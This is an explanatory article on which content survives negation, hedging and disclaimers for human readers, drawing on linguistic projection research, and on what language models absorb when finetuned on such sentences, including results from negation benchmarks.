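# What content survives negation when language models learn from text

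## What a negated or hedged sentence still says

In much of the text that language models learn from, writers deny claims, doubt them or report them second-hand. Encyclopedias correct common mistakes, newspapers write "reportedly", and fact-checkers have to repeat a false claim to reject it. What a model treats as true after training on such text is a practical question for whoever chooses the training data. Linguists and philosophers have long studied the related question of which parts of a sentence's content remain for human readers when a writer negates or weakens it.

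Linguists call the survival of content under negation or hedging *projection*. Their theory is detailed enough to yield predictions about language models too, if we distinguish what a model does with a sentence in its context from what it retains after training on that sentence.

### The family of sentences

Take an invented person and an invented sentence about her: "Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, has stopped keeping bees."

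If this sentence is true, then Odile keeps no bees now, she used to keep some, and she is a harbour pilot. All three are *entailments*, things that must be true if the sentence is true, but they are conveyed in different ways. The new information is that she keeps no bees now. That she used to keep them is a *presupposition*, something taken for granted. The word "stopped" is its *trigger*, the word or construction that introduces a presupposition. Her job is given in an *appositive*, a side remark set off by commas.

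The standard way to tell these apart is the family-of-sentences test, which Koev describes in *Meaning Projection*, a survey of the field. One rewrites the sentence in four ways: with a negation, as a question, under "if", and under "might". Each of these *entailment-cancelling operators* removes the sentence's ordinary entailments. One then checks what a reader would still take from each version.

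| Version | She keeps no bees now | She used to keep bees | She is a harbour pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, has stopped keeping bees. | yes | yes | yes |
| Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, hasn't stopped keeping bees. | no | yes | yes |
| Has Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, stopped keeping bees? | open | yes | yes |
| If Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, has stopped keeping bees, her neighbours will be glad. | open | yes | yes |
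| Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, might have stopped keeping bees. | open | yes | yes |

Besides losing the first implication, the negated version gives the reader a positive fact about the present. If Odile used to keep bees and hasn't stopped, she still keeps them.

According to *What projects and why* (Simons, Tonhauser and colleagues, 2010), an implication projects if it survives when its trigger is under an entailment-cancelling operator. The paper applies this test to "Carla stopped smoking" in English and Paraguayan Guaraní, and the same implication survives in both languages. *How Projective is Projective Content?* (Tonhauser, Beaver and Degen) defines projective content as content to which we may take a speaker to be committed even under such an operator. The "may" matters because people draw some of these inferences much more firmly than others. A speaker can also be committed to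 something false. Someone who writes that the king of France isn't bald is committed to France having a king, although it doesn't have one.

When a verb takes a whole clause, what survives negation can depend on the verb. Onea and Benz, in *Projective content*, compare "Skylar knows that Ashanti is very progressive" with "Skylar correctly believes that Ashanti is very progressive". The two seem nearly synonymous, and both imply that Ashanti is progressive. Under negation, "does not know" still commits the speaker to that claim, while "does not correctly believe" implies only that Skylar thinks Ashanti is progressive. Plain "does not believe" implies nothing about the speaker's own view. "Know", "discover" and "regret" are *factive verbs*, which linguists have traditionally taken to presuppose the clause after them.

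Presupposition triggers are very common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists "the", names, "before" and "after" clauses, "every", manner adverbs ("ducked quickly" presupposes ducking) and sentences of the form "it was X who did it", among others, and calls its list a small sample. So a corpus made up entirely of denials would still contain many presuppositions.

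Roberts and Simons (2023), in *Preconditions and Projection*, argue that "stop" projects the earlier bee-keeping, and not the later lack of it, because the projecting part describes a precondition of the event. Nobody can leave Delaware without having been in Delaware, and nobody can come to know that Strasbourg is in France unless it is. Their test for a precondition is whether the event would still have been possible without it. Jane can't fall off a ladder unless she is on it, so her being on it is a precondition. Her being off the ladder is not a precondition, since she could fall without already being off it. If they are right, presuppositions of this sort follow from ordinary knowledge of what stopping and knowing involve, and nobody has to learn them word by word. A model would then be more likely to pick them up, since it needs that knowledge for so much else.

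### The main point and everything else

Presuppositions and appositives both survive negation, and neither is usually the main point of an utterance. The main point, which a plain "no" denies, is called *at-issue content*, and the rest is *not-at-issue*. Someone who answers "no" to the sentence about Odile is saying that she still keeps bees, but isn't disputing her job. Challenging a presupposition takes a more disruptive reply. Onea and Benz describe a test that uses the phrase "hey, wait a minute", which sounds natural before an objection to what a sentence took for granted and odd before an objection to what it asserted.

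Simons and colleagues explain this observation by proposing that negation, "if" and "might" typically affect only the at-issue content and leave the rest intact. A proposition is at-issue if settling whether it is true would at least partly answer the question the conversation is addressing at that moment, whether or not anyone has said that question aloud. Suppose someone asks a nutritionist what was most surprising about a class of six-year-olds, and the nutritionist replies, "They didn't know that you can eat raw vegetables." Whether one can eat raw vegetables doesn't help answer the question, so that proposition is not-at-issue and it projects. Whether the children knew it does help, so that proposition is at-issue and the negation applies to it.

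Not-at-issue status and projection don't always go together. In one of Koev's examples, someone asks what happened after a satellite began sending bogus data and is told that the space agency claimed there was water on Jupiter. Whether there was water is not at issue, yet the speaker isn't committed to it. In another, someone asks why Jon isn't in his office and is told that he might be talking with "the director, who fired him on a whim". The firing is at issue because it helps explain Jon's absence, but it still projects. It seems safest to treat not-at-issue status as a strong correlate of projection and leave open whether it is the cause.

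Stress can change what a speaker takes for granted, and print mostly leaves stress out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a warning to a student about what will happen if the teaching assistant discovers that the student's work is plagiarized. With the stress on "discovers", the speaker seems to hold that the work *is* plagiarized. With the stress on "plagiarized", the speaker is less committed to that, because the question is now whether there was plagiarism. A reader has to infer from context which question is at issue, and so would a model.

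A presupposition typically presents its content as old information and an appositive as new. Simons and colleagues point out that it's strange to call Bob "a sledder" in an appositive right after saying he is one. This difference bears on learning because an appositive is a normal place to put a fact the reader lacks.

### Holes, plugs and filters

So far the operators have behaved alike, but they don't always. The linguist Karttunen (1973) gave the first systematic account of the differences in *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, sorting the words that embed one sentence in another into three groups.

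*Holes* are expressions that preserve every presupposition of the sentence embedded under them. "Know", "regret", "manage", "be possible" and ordinary "not" are holes, so "It's possible that Odile has stopped keeping bees" still commits its writer to the claim that she used to keep them.

*Plugs* are verbs that block all the presuppositions of the clause they introduce. Karttunen included verbs of saying among them, such as "say", "tell", "promise", "accuse" and "order". His example, "Cecilia asked Fred to kiss her again", can be true and sincerely reported even if Fred had never kissed her. Cecilia must have thought he had, but the person reporting her request needn't. This matters for *hedges*, wordings that weaken commitment, because so many of them attribute a claim to someone else. "The newspaper said that Odile Brask had stopped keeping bees" commits its writer to what the newspaper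 said. On Karttunen's account, it does not commit the writer to her having stopped, or even to her ever having kept bees, whereas "might have stopped" still commits the writer to her having kept them. Koev's treatment of "allegedly" adds that a hedge can also contribute information, in this case that the speaker has heard the claim from somebody.

*Filters* let some presuppositions through and hold others back, and the connectives "if", "and" and "or" belong here. For a sentence "if A then B", Karttunen's rule has two parts:

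- whatever A presupposes, the whole sentence presupposes;
- whatever B presupposes, the whole sentence presupposes, unless A entails it.

"If the summer was wet, Odile has stopped keeping bees" commits the writer to Odile having kept bees, since a wet summer entails nothing about them. "If Odile ever kept bees, she has stopped keeping them" doesn't, because the "if" clause already supposes that she did. Karttunen then had to loosen the rule to account for background knowledge. In "If Odile belonged to the apiary club, she has stopped keeping bees," belonging to the club doesn't by itself entail keeping bees. But if a reader knows that every member kept them, her membership and that knowledge together do entail it, and the sentence no longer presupposes that she kept bees. What a compound sentence presupposes therefore depends on what its readers already assume, and Karttunen concluded that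 one can't list the presuppositions of such sentences in the abstract. Two readers with different background knowledge can correctly infer different things from the same sentence, and presumably so can two models.

Karttunen's informants disagreed about whether "Bill believes that Fred has stopped beating Zelda" commits the speaker to the claim that Fred used to beat Zelda. He ended up classing "believe" and related verbs with the plugs, but said he wasn't convinced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two fairly robust inferences from such sentences. From "Barney believes that his sister is drunk", readers conclude both that Barney has a sister and that he thinks he has one. Theorists still disagree about which inference is the presupposition and which the reader adds.

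### Cancelling a presupposition, and quietly accepting one

Even a hole sometimes blocks a presupposition. "The king of France isn't bald, because there is no king of France" makes sense, though its writer clearly doesn't believe there is a king. Linguists call this *cancellation*, and it works only when the presupposition's trigger is under an operator. "Odile hasn't stopped keeping bees, because she never kept any" is fine, but "Odile has stopped keeping bees, but she never kept any" is a contradiction. Karttunen explained the king of France example by giving "not" two senses, a common one that is a hole and a rarer one that rejects the whole sentence and is a plug. Appositives are harder to cancel. "Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, hasn't stopped keeping bees, and she isn't a harbour pilot" sounds like a mistake, although Koev records an apparent exception in which "it's not the case that"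 cancels an appositive.

Context can cancel a presupposition without an outright denial. Onea and Benz imagine a speaker who wants to know whether Bilge wrote a certain programme. The speaker has asked Imani, the one person who would know, and reports that he "isn't aware that Bilge wrote the programme", then concludes that she probably didn't. Saying that someone "isn't aware" of something ordinarily commits the speaker to its being true, but here Imani's unawareness is evidence that Bilge didn't write the programme. The first person has a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a general who said "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive" and added that he didn't know whether the man was dead, either.

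The opposite process is *accommodation*, in which a hearer quietly accepts a presupposition that was new to them. A speaker can mention "Fred's sister" to people who didn't know Fred had one, and they add her to what they know. Such cases are common, although Stalnaker (1973) described presuppositions as background assumptions that people may use "without being spoken - sometimes without being noticed", which suggests that both parties already share them. Roberts and Simons cite evidence that most triggers work perfectly well when the presupposition is new to the hearer. The exceptions are words such as "too" and pronouns, which need something earlier in the conversation to refer back to.

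Accommodation is the part of the theory that matters most for machine learning. When a training document is the first to mention Odile Brask, the model has no background about her in common with the author, so everything the document presupposes about her is new. If the model learns from presuppositions at all, it is doing something like accommodating them. Human hearers do this readily only when the new information is uncontentious and connects to what they know. They accept without notice that Fred has a sister, but would probably say "hey, wait a minute" if a sentence presupposed that he has a submarine. They also prefer to accept a presupposition as fact, not just as part of the possibility under discussion. "Maybe Betty is trying to give up drinking" normally leaves people thinking that Betty drank and unsure only whether she is trying to stop.

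### What training on a sentence does

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, a very large set of adjustable numbers, written $\theta$. Training on a text $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ means adjusting $\theta$ to reduce the *loss*:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

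Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next, so reducing the sum makes the text more probable under the model. *Finetuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts, often with the same loss.

The loss formula takes a string of tokens and a set of weights, with no input for whether the string is accurate or whether its author meant it. If each word counts as one token, "It is true that Odile Brask keeps bees" and "It is false that Odile Brask keeps bees" each contribute eight terms to the loss. Only one target word differs ("true" or "false"), and the five after it are the same but have a slightly different context. Training on either sentence raises the probability of "keeps bees" after "Odile Brask". Whether that increase is limited to contexts containing the word "false" or spreads to others depends on how the model represents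 the sentence, and can't be determined from the loss on this one sentence.

Truth and an author's commitments can still affect the weights indirectly, because tracking them improves prediction. Documents about the same world tend to agree with one another, so a model that has learned the facts will predict many documents better than one that hasn't. An author who has written that Odile doesn't keep bees is also unlikely to describe her hives two paragraphs later, so predicting those paragraphs well requires keeping track of which claims the author is committed to.

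When a model reads a sentence *in context*, the sentence is in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. The model computes the probability of an answer given both the sentence and a question, so it can use the word "not" directly. After training on the sentence, the model computes the probability of an answer given the question alone, and the sentence affects the result only through the small change it made to the weights. From here on, a model *absorbs* a proposition if training on text that contains it leads the model to answer questions as if the proposition were true, even when that text is no longer in view.

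A model that can work out what a writer is committed to won't necessarily acquire those commitments when it is trained on the writer's text. Most tests of how models handle negation and presupposition use *natural language inference* (NLI), in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Both sentences are in the prompt, so a perfect score would show that the model can work out the writer's commitments, but not whether it would acquire them through training.

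### Three predictions

Suppose we finetune a model on many documents that contain one kind of sentence about Odile, then ask it about her with no document in the prompt. There are at least three things it might have learned.

A language model might absorb what a careful reader would take the writer to be committed to, which we call the *commitment* prediction. Predicting text well already requires tracking writers' commitments, so a model may store a new sentence in terms of what its writer is committed to.

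The model might learn to associate whatever the text mentions together, which is the *mention* prediction. Training would strengthen the link between "Odile Brask" and "bees" whatever words come between them, and because of that link the model might answer "yes" to a later question containing both.

Or the model might learn only that texts of this kind contain such statements (the *text-type* prediction), which would give an equally low loss. It would complete "Odile Brask does not keep" with "bees" when the prompt looks like one of the training documents, but its answer to a plain question about her would not change.

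The table applies the three predictions to six kinds of wording. Its last three columns give the model's expected answer after training under each prediction. The table is this reference's derivation from the linguistics and the loss above, and none of the linguists cited proposed it.

| Wording | Training text | Question afterwards | Commitment | Mention | Text type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated main clause | Odile Brask does not keep bees. | Does she keep bees? | no | yes | as before |
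| Presupposition under negation | Odile Brask hasn't stopped keeping bees. | Did she keep bees in the past? | yes | yes | as before |
| Factive complement | Her sister doesn't know that Odile Brask keeps bees. | Does she keep bees? | yes | yes | as before |
| Hedged clause | Odile Brask might keep bees. | Does she keep bees? | possibly | yes | as before |
| Appositive | Odile Brask, a harbour pilot, doesn't own a car. | Is she a harbour pilot? | yes | yes | as before |
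| Disclaimed document | Every statement below is false. Odile Brask keeps bees. | Does she keep bees? | no | yes | as before |

For three of the wordings (the presupposition, the factive complement and the appositive), commitment and mention predict the same answer. A "yes" from the model therefore shows that it learned something general about Odile, but not that it grasps presupposition, since a crude association between her name and the topic would produce the same answer. Separating the two predictions requires a matched sentence with nearly the same words but a different commitment. One example is "Odile Brask hasn't *started* keeping bees". "Start" presupposes that she wasn't keeping them before, so a careful reader concludes that she has no bees, but the mention prediction is still "yes". For the factive verb, the matched sentence is "Her sister doesn't *think* that Odile Brask keeps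 bees", which doesn't commit the writer to anything about the bees.

A *disclaimer* is a separate statement that a document or passage is false, fictional or unreliable. "Not" and "might" apply to a clause in their own sentence, but a disclaimer is a sentence of its own, and the claim that follows it has the form of a plain assertion. A hedge can also cover a later sentence, but only if a word in that sentence signals it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "A wolf might come to the door" can be followed by "It would eat you" but not by "It's brown", because only "would" keeps the second sentence inside the supposition. "Odile Brask keeps bees" has no such word, so the reader has to remember the warning and apply it to each sentence by reasoning. This makes the commitment prediction harder for a model to meet here than anywhere else in the table, and some models have indeed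 absorbed claims from documents labelled false. It is also unclear what the theory predicts for presuppositions inside such a document. If "Odile Brask has stopped keeping bees" is false, she may still keep them, or she may never have had any.

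## How strongly human readers draw these inferences

The commitment prediction compares a trained model with a careful reader, so testing it requires measuring what careful readers conclude. Linguists long relied on their own intuitions for this, and usually sorted content into two categories, what projects and what doesn't. When experimenters asked hundreds of readers without linguistic training, the answers fell along a continuum.

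### Rating a speaker's certainty

Tonhauser and colleagues asked participants to imagine overhearing a question in the kitchen at a party. In one case, Patrick asks, "Was Martha's new car, a BMW, expensive?" Participants then used a slider from "no" (0) to "yes" (1) to rate whether Patrick is certain that Martha's new car is a BMW. A question cancels ordinary entailments, so a high rating means that the content projected.

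Two experiments, with 210 and 235 participants after exclusions, covered 19 expressions between them. The researchers left out pronouns and other expressions that need something earlier in the conversation to refer back to. These are some of the average ratings from the first experiment:

| Expression | Example | Mean certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Side remark with "who" or "which" | Is Mike, who visited Alcatraz, a history fan? | 0.96 |
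| "be annoyed" | Is Joyce annoyed that Samantha has a new hat? | 0.96 |
| "know" | Does Jane know that Mike visited Alcatraz? | 0.92 |
| "discover" | Did Jane discover that Mike visited Alcatraz? | 0.86 |
| "only" | Do these muffins only have blueberries in them? | 0.76 |
| None (plain question) | Did Mike visit Alcatraz? | 0.07 |

Even "only", the weakest of the nine expressions in that experiment, was rated much closer to a side remark than to a plain question. "Stop" was rated below side remarks and about the same as "discover". For all nine, at least half of the participants gave ratings near the top of the scale, so the averages differ mainly because some readers were less sure than others. About a third of participants rated everything highly.

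Karttunen's account doesn't predict these differences. A question is neither a plug nor a filter, so every presupposition in the table should come through it to about the same extent.

Participants judged what Patrick was certain of while they could see his words. The study did not test whether they came to believe it themselves, or what they remembered a week later. The ratings can therefore serve as a standard for how models interpret text in context, but not for what they retain from training.

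### Distance from the main point

Simons and colleagues proposed that content projects when it is not at-issue. Tonhauser and colleagues later made this a matter of degree with their *Gradient Projection Principle*, which holds that content under an entailment-cancelling operator projects to the extent that it is not at-issue.

Testing the principle requires a separate measure of at-issueness, so in another block of the same experiments, participants rated whether Patrick was *asking whether* Martha's new car is a BMW. A "no" counted as evidence that this content was not at-issue. When averaged by expression, the two ratings correlated at 0.85 across the nine mixed constructions of the first experiment and 0.99 across the 12 clause-taking predicates of the second.

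Those correlations are weaker than they look. Without averaging over the different sentence contents, they drop to 0.45 and 0.44. The two questions are also nearly opposites, since someone who is certain of something is hardly asking about it. The researchers recognized this problem and ran a second test, in which new participants read a short dialogue. Fred says that Martha's new car, a BMW, was expensive. Carla asks, "Are you sure?" Fred replies that he is sure that Martha's new car is a BMW. If a participant thinks this doesn't answer Carla's question, then the make of the car wasn't the point of Fred's first remark. Measured this way, at-issueness still predicted projection for the mixed constructions, with a correlation of 0.84. For the clause-taking predicates, the correlation was only 0.54, and the effect was not significant in the statistical model. So the principle works well for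 separating a side remark from "only", but is less reliable for ranking verbs against each other.

A later paper, *Projection inferences*, reports two experiments on 20 clause-taking verbs and phrases, with about 500 participants analysed in each. For 14 of the 20, including "know", "discover", "inform" and "admit", readers took the speaker to be more certain that the clause was true when they took it to be further from the main point. For "suggest", the relation was reversed. "Think", "say", "pretend", "prove" and "establish" showed no consistent effect.

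The paper offers an explanation for some of the exceptions. "Pretend" implies that the clause is false, and choosing "think" or "suggest" over "know" hints that the speaker doesn't vouch for the clause. Moving such a clause into the background can't make the speaker more committed to it if the verb suggests that they aren't. Koev's example about water on Jupiter works the same way. The explanation doesn't cover "say", "prove" and "establish", whose results changed between the two experiments. At-issueness ratings were also less stable between experiments than certainty ratings, so some of the variation may be measurement noise.

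### Plausible content projects more strongly

Readers' own beliefs affect what they take a speaker to believe. To measure this effect, Degen and Tonhauser (2021), in *Prior beliefs modulate projection*, wrote 20 clauses and paired each with two background facts. For the clause "Julian dances salsa", a participant learned either that Julian is Cuban or that Julian is German. The participant rated how likely it was that Julian dances salsa. In a separate block, the participant overheard someone ask a question in which the clause followed a verb such as "know" or "announce", and rated how certain that speaker was that Julian dances salsa.

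The more favourable fact raised participants' own estimates by 0.45 on the 0-to-1 scale and their ratings of the speaker's certainty by 0.14, roughly a third as much. The researchers repeated the experiment with separate groups to rule out people carrying an answer over from one block to the other, and the effects were 0.54 and 0.18. In the original experiment, a participant's own estimate predicted their certainty rating better than either the fact they had been given or the group's average estimate did. Two people who read the same question can therefore reasonably differ about what its speaker takes for granted.

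Degen and Tonhauser explain the effect as ordinary probabilistic reasoning. Listeners combine their prior beliefs with what the utterance suggests, so the more likely they found the content beforehand, the more likely they find it afterward. The same reasoning would explain why listeners accept that Fred has a sister but not that he has a submarine.

Earlier evidence on plausibility was mixed. As Degen and Tonhauser recount, Mahler found that politically charged claims about the American economy projected more when they suited the speaker's party. Lorson tested gender stereotypes with the verb "stop", comparing "Did James stop working as a plumber?" with the same question about Linda, and found no effect. A first name is a much weaker cue than an explicit background fact, and "stop" is a different kind of trigger, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. The plausibility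 effect is well established for clauses after verbs but unsettled for "stop".

*Projection inferences* confirms the effect for each of its 20 verbs. The effect was weaker when participants had just rated what the speaker was asking about, perhaps because that drew their attention away from the background facts. Plausibility and at-issueness did not interact systematically, and readers did not consistently treat plausible content as further from the main point. These data suggest that the two influences are separate and that an experiment can vary one while holding the other fixed.

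### No clean line around the factive verbs

If "know" and "discover" belong to a special class of factive verbs, verbs in that class should project more than any predicate outside it. Degen and Tonhauser tested this with 20 predicates in *Are there factive predicates?* (2022). Five were standard examples of factives: "know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed". The other 15 ranged from "acknowledge" and "inform" to "think" and "pretend".

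The five factive predicates did not all rank above the 15 supposedly non-factive ones. Content under "acknowledge" and "hear" projected more than content under "reveal", and content under "inform" projected more than content under "discover". Content under all 15 supposedly non-factive predicates projected more than the content of a plain question. The ranking was similarly gradual when participants chose between "yes" and "no" instead of using a slider.

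Some linguists also require a factive verb to entail its clause in a simple positive sentence. Degen and Tonhauser tested predicates for this entailment with two tasks, each in a slider and a yes/no version. In the first, participants judged, for example, whether it follows from Edward having proved that Grace visited her sister that she did visit her. In the second, they judged whether it is contradictory to say, for example, that Edward heard that Mary is pregnant, but she isn't. No predicate matched the clear cases of entailment in all four versions.

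Even "know" can introduce a false clause. In one of the paper's examples, everyone knew that stress caused ulcers, before two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. Sentences like this must be fairly common in histories of science and in articles that correct popular errors. A model that learned to accept whatever follows "knew that" would learn the errors along with the facts.

### Whether the operator matters

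Most of these ratings come from questions, whereas the wordings that matter most for training data are negations and hedges. Hofmann, de Marneffe and Tonhauser, in *Projection variation*, put the same 20 predicates under all four operators and collected ratings from 2,682 people. The averages were close together:

| Operator | Mean certainty across 20 predicates |
|---|---|
| "perhaps" | 0.48 |
| negation | 0.48 |
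| question | 0.52 |
| "if" | 0.56 |

The averages for the four operators are all near the middle of the scale because "pretend", "think" and "say" lower them. Treating the operators as one family is a fair approximation when averaging over many verbs, but a rougher one for individual verbs. The clause after "know" projected most from questions, less from negation and "if", and least from "perhaps". The clause after "reveal" projected most from "if" and least from negation and "perhaps", which were level. No operator cleanly separated factive from non-factive predicates.

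Karttunen suggested in 1971 that "discover" and "realize" keep their presuppositions under negation but can lose them in questions, under "if" and under expressions of possibility, while "regret" keeps its presupposition everywhere. Hofmann and colleagues did not find this pattern, and neither did Sieker and Solstad in *Projective variability of (semi)factive verbs in family of sentence contexts*, which tested six German verbs with 105 participants. The three supposedly full factives averaged 0.85 and the three "semifactives" 0.86, and both groups' averages varied similarly across the operators.

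The two studies disagree about negation. In the German data, the clauses projected more from under negation than from under any other operator, while in the English data negation ranked near the bottom on average. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the choice of verbs may be responsible, since the German study included only verbs that are arguably factive, though the languages and the sentences differed too. Experiments on models that compare "not" with "might" should therefore use the same verb with both, because otherwise a difference between verbs could be mistaken for a difference between operators.

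### Degrees of commitment, or two readings

An average of 0.86 for "discover" could mean that every reader thought the speaker fairly certain, or that most readers thought the speaker completely certain and the rest didn't. Tonhauser and colleagues mentioned both possibilities and took no firm position, although they mostly wrote in terms of degrees of commitment.

Grove and White argue for a mixture of readings in *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge*. Their example is "my uncle is running the race", which can mean that he is competing in it or organising it. If people rate how likely the uncle is to have good managerial skills on a scale of 1 to 10, those who picture a runner might answer 2 and those who picture an organiser might answer 8. The average would be about 5 even if nobody chose 5. Perhaps a verb like "discover" also projects fully on some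 occasions and not at all on others, and readers are unsure which kind they are dealing with.

To test this, Grove and White built statistical models of the ratings from the plausibility experiment. Let $v$ be the probability that a verb's clause projects and $w$ the probability that the clause is true given the background fact. In the models a reader accepts the clause if it projects or if general knowledge supports it anyway, which gives an expected rating of

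$$v + (1 - v)\,w.$$

This average is the same whether $v$ and $w$ stand for degrees of confidence within one reader or for the share of occasions on which a reader is completely sure. What differs is the spread of the individual ratings. With $v = 0.6$ and $w = 0.5$, the average is 0.8 in every case, and before adding any noise the four possible models predict the following:

| Effect of the verb | Effect of world knowledge | Predicted ratings |
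|---|---|---|
| all-or-nothing | graded | 60% at 1, 40% at 0.5 |
| graded | graded | all at 0.8 |
| all-or-nothing | all-or-nothing | 80% at 1, 20% at 0 |
| graded | all-or-nothing | 50% at 1, 50% at 0.6 |

Grove and White then added response error and differences between participants, fitted each model to the data, and scored the models on fit, with a penalty for complexity. The fully graded model scored worst, largely because it predicts smooth distributions, while the real distributions of ratings often dip in the middle of the scale. The model with an all-or-nothing verb and graded world knowledge scored best. It also scored best on a replication with 288 participants and on two smaller datasets whose clauses had almost no content, with questions about whether someone discovered that "a particular thing happened" or that "X happened".

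This is good evidence that readers' judgments about these verbs are a mixture, but it doesn't settle much else. Each model treats all 20 verbs as graded or all 20 as discrete, and none fits perfectly. The models fitted "think" and "pretend" badly until the researchers allowed for readers who infer that the clause is false. That change improved the best model but didn't affect which model was best. The models also simplify by treating a rating of the speaker's certainty as the probability that the clause is true.

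Grove and White agree that none of the 20 verbs seems to be factive in all of its uses, so the result does not restore the traditional list of factive verbs. But they cite work by Kane, Gantt and White that recovers a coherent class of factives, partly from data on which sentence structures each verb can appear in. The clearest members of that class are emotional verbs such as "love" and "hate", while "know" and "realize" fall outside it and produce weaker inferences. It is still unclear why a verb would have two kinds of use. It might have two senses, occur in two grammatical structures, or appear in two kinds of conversation, in only one of which the speakers already take the clause for granted.

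### What a trained model should absorb

We can now make the commitment prediction a matter of degree instead of a yes or no. Suppose we train separate copies of a model on different sentences about Odile Brask and measure how much the training raises each copy's probability of answering that she keeps bees. If the model stores commitments as human readers judge them, a side remark ("Odile Brask, who keeps bees, doesn't own a car") should raise it most. "Her sister doesn't know that Odile Brask keeps bees" should raise it slightly less. Replacing "doesn't know" with "hasn't discovered" should make the increase smaller still, and replacing it with "doesn't think" should make it far smaller.

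The mention prediction gives no reason to expect this order, since every version puts Odile and the bees in one sentence.

A model should also absorb a plausible presupposition, such as that Odile keeps bees, more readily than an implausible one, such as that she keeps crocodiles. But this would be poor evidence for the commitment prediction. The model probably leans towards "yes" on the bees before any training, so absorption has to be measured as a change from that starting point. Even then, a model that only associated words might form the likelier association faster.

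A better test is to vary how far the claim is from the main point, because the surrounding text can change this while the sentence stays the same. Take "Her sister hasn't discovered that Odile Brask keeps bees." In a document that has just asked why the sister never asks for honey, the beekeeping is background that the writer presents as true. After the question "Does Odile Brask keep bees?", the sister's failure to discover it reads more like evidence that Odile doesn't. If models learn more from claims the writer is committed to, they should absorb the beekeeping claim more from the honey document. The human results suggest that this difference should appear with verbs like "know" and "discover", but give little reason to expect it with "think" or "say".

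If Grove and White are right, the gradation may exist only in the averages. A model might completely absorb some claims that appear under "hasn't discovered" and not absorb others at all. An experiment would have to report results for each claim to detect this pattern.

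## The word "not" inside a sentence

The theory is clearest for negated main clauses. "Odile Brask does not keep bees" commits its writer to her not keeping bees, and no part of the claim that she keeps them survives the negation. If a model trained on that sentence later answers that she keeps bees, it has learned something the writer denied, and disputes about triggers or context don't excuse the error.

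Most experiments on "not" test how models read the word in context, without training them on negated sentences. Researchers give a model a negated prompt and ask about facts it learned from other text. The results still bear on the commitment prediction, because a model that can't use a "not" in its prompt is unlikely to make good use of one in its training data.

### Filling in the blank

The best-known early test is Kassner and Schütze's *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019). They inserted a negation by hand into each template or question in LAMA, an existing set of fill-in-the-blank facts, which produced 42,867 negated sentences. They then compared several models' predictions for the original and negated sentences. One of the models was BERT, which learns by filling blanks in the middle of a text. BERT's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and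 "Birds cannot ___", with slightly more confidence for the negated sentence.

The models often gave the same first choice with and without the negation. On the largest group of facts, the larger of two BERT models did so 45% of the time, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so 89% of the time. The models' full rankings of candidate words also changed little, with rank correlations mostly above 0.85. For comparison, Kassner and Schütze tested pairs such as "Einstein was born in" and "Newton was born in", and found that changing the person generally altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

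They also tried putting a stray word before the question. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Misleading words, chosen because the model already found them fairly plausible, lowered its precision by between 30 and 100 percentage points, depending on the source of the facts. Mentioning the word was enough to produce this effect, even though the prompt never asserted that birds talk, which is what the mention prediction implies for text in context.

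Ettinger had reached a similar conclusion with diagnostics from psycholinguistics, on two much smaller sets of 72 and 16 sentences. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) summarizes her result as showing that BERT disregards negation cues when it fills in a blank.

Answers to blanks after "not" can be hard to interpret, however, because a language model predicts what people write, and people mostly deny things that somebody might have believed. "Birds cannot fly" may well be more common in real text than "Birds cannot file taxes", since writers discuss penguins, injured birds and birds in cages. So even a perfect predictor of text would sometimes fill the blank after "not" with the word that makes the affirmative sentence true. Kassner and Schütze noticed a few cases where BERT's predictions matched writing habits. After "The capital of X is not", its top words were "listed",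 "known" and "mentioned", which often follow such phrases. Writing habits can't easily explain why whole rankings stayed nearly the same, but they do make any single repeated answer ambiguous.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

One might expect this weakness to fade as models grow. Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested that with 3,360 negated statements such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ___", each with a list of wrong completions ("painkiller", "drug", "medicine"). They scored a model by its *weighted hit rate*:

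$$\text{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\mathbb{1}(w_i \in W)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_k$ are the model's top $k$ words, $c_i$ is its confidence in each, and $W$ is the list of wrong completions. The score is the confidence-weighted share of wrong words, so lower is better.

Within the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, did best, and scores got worse with size. The 6-billion-parameter model scored 0.083. GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172, and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.195.

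This result may not mean that larger models are less sensitive to negation, because a model can also score well on this metric by lacking the relevant knowledge. A small model that doesn't associate ibuprofen with painkillers will avoid the wrong words even if it ignores the "not". *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) raises the same objection to negated LAMA, where a model that answered at random whenever it saw a negation would make no errors.

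Natural language inference tests don't have this flaw, because a model that has learned nothing scores no better than chance. Instruction tuning greatly improved accuracy on these tests. The table gives the accuracies Truong and colleagues reported, in percent.

| Inference test | Random guessing | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT, told the task involves negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI with "not" added | 33 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
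| MNLI with "not" added | 33 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 |
| RTE with "not" added | 50 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| NaN-NLI (part of a clause negated) | 33 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| MoNLI (negation and word classes) | 50 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 |

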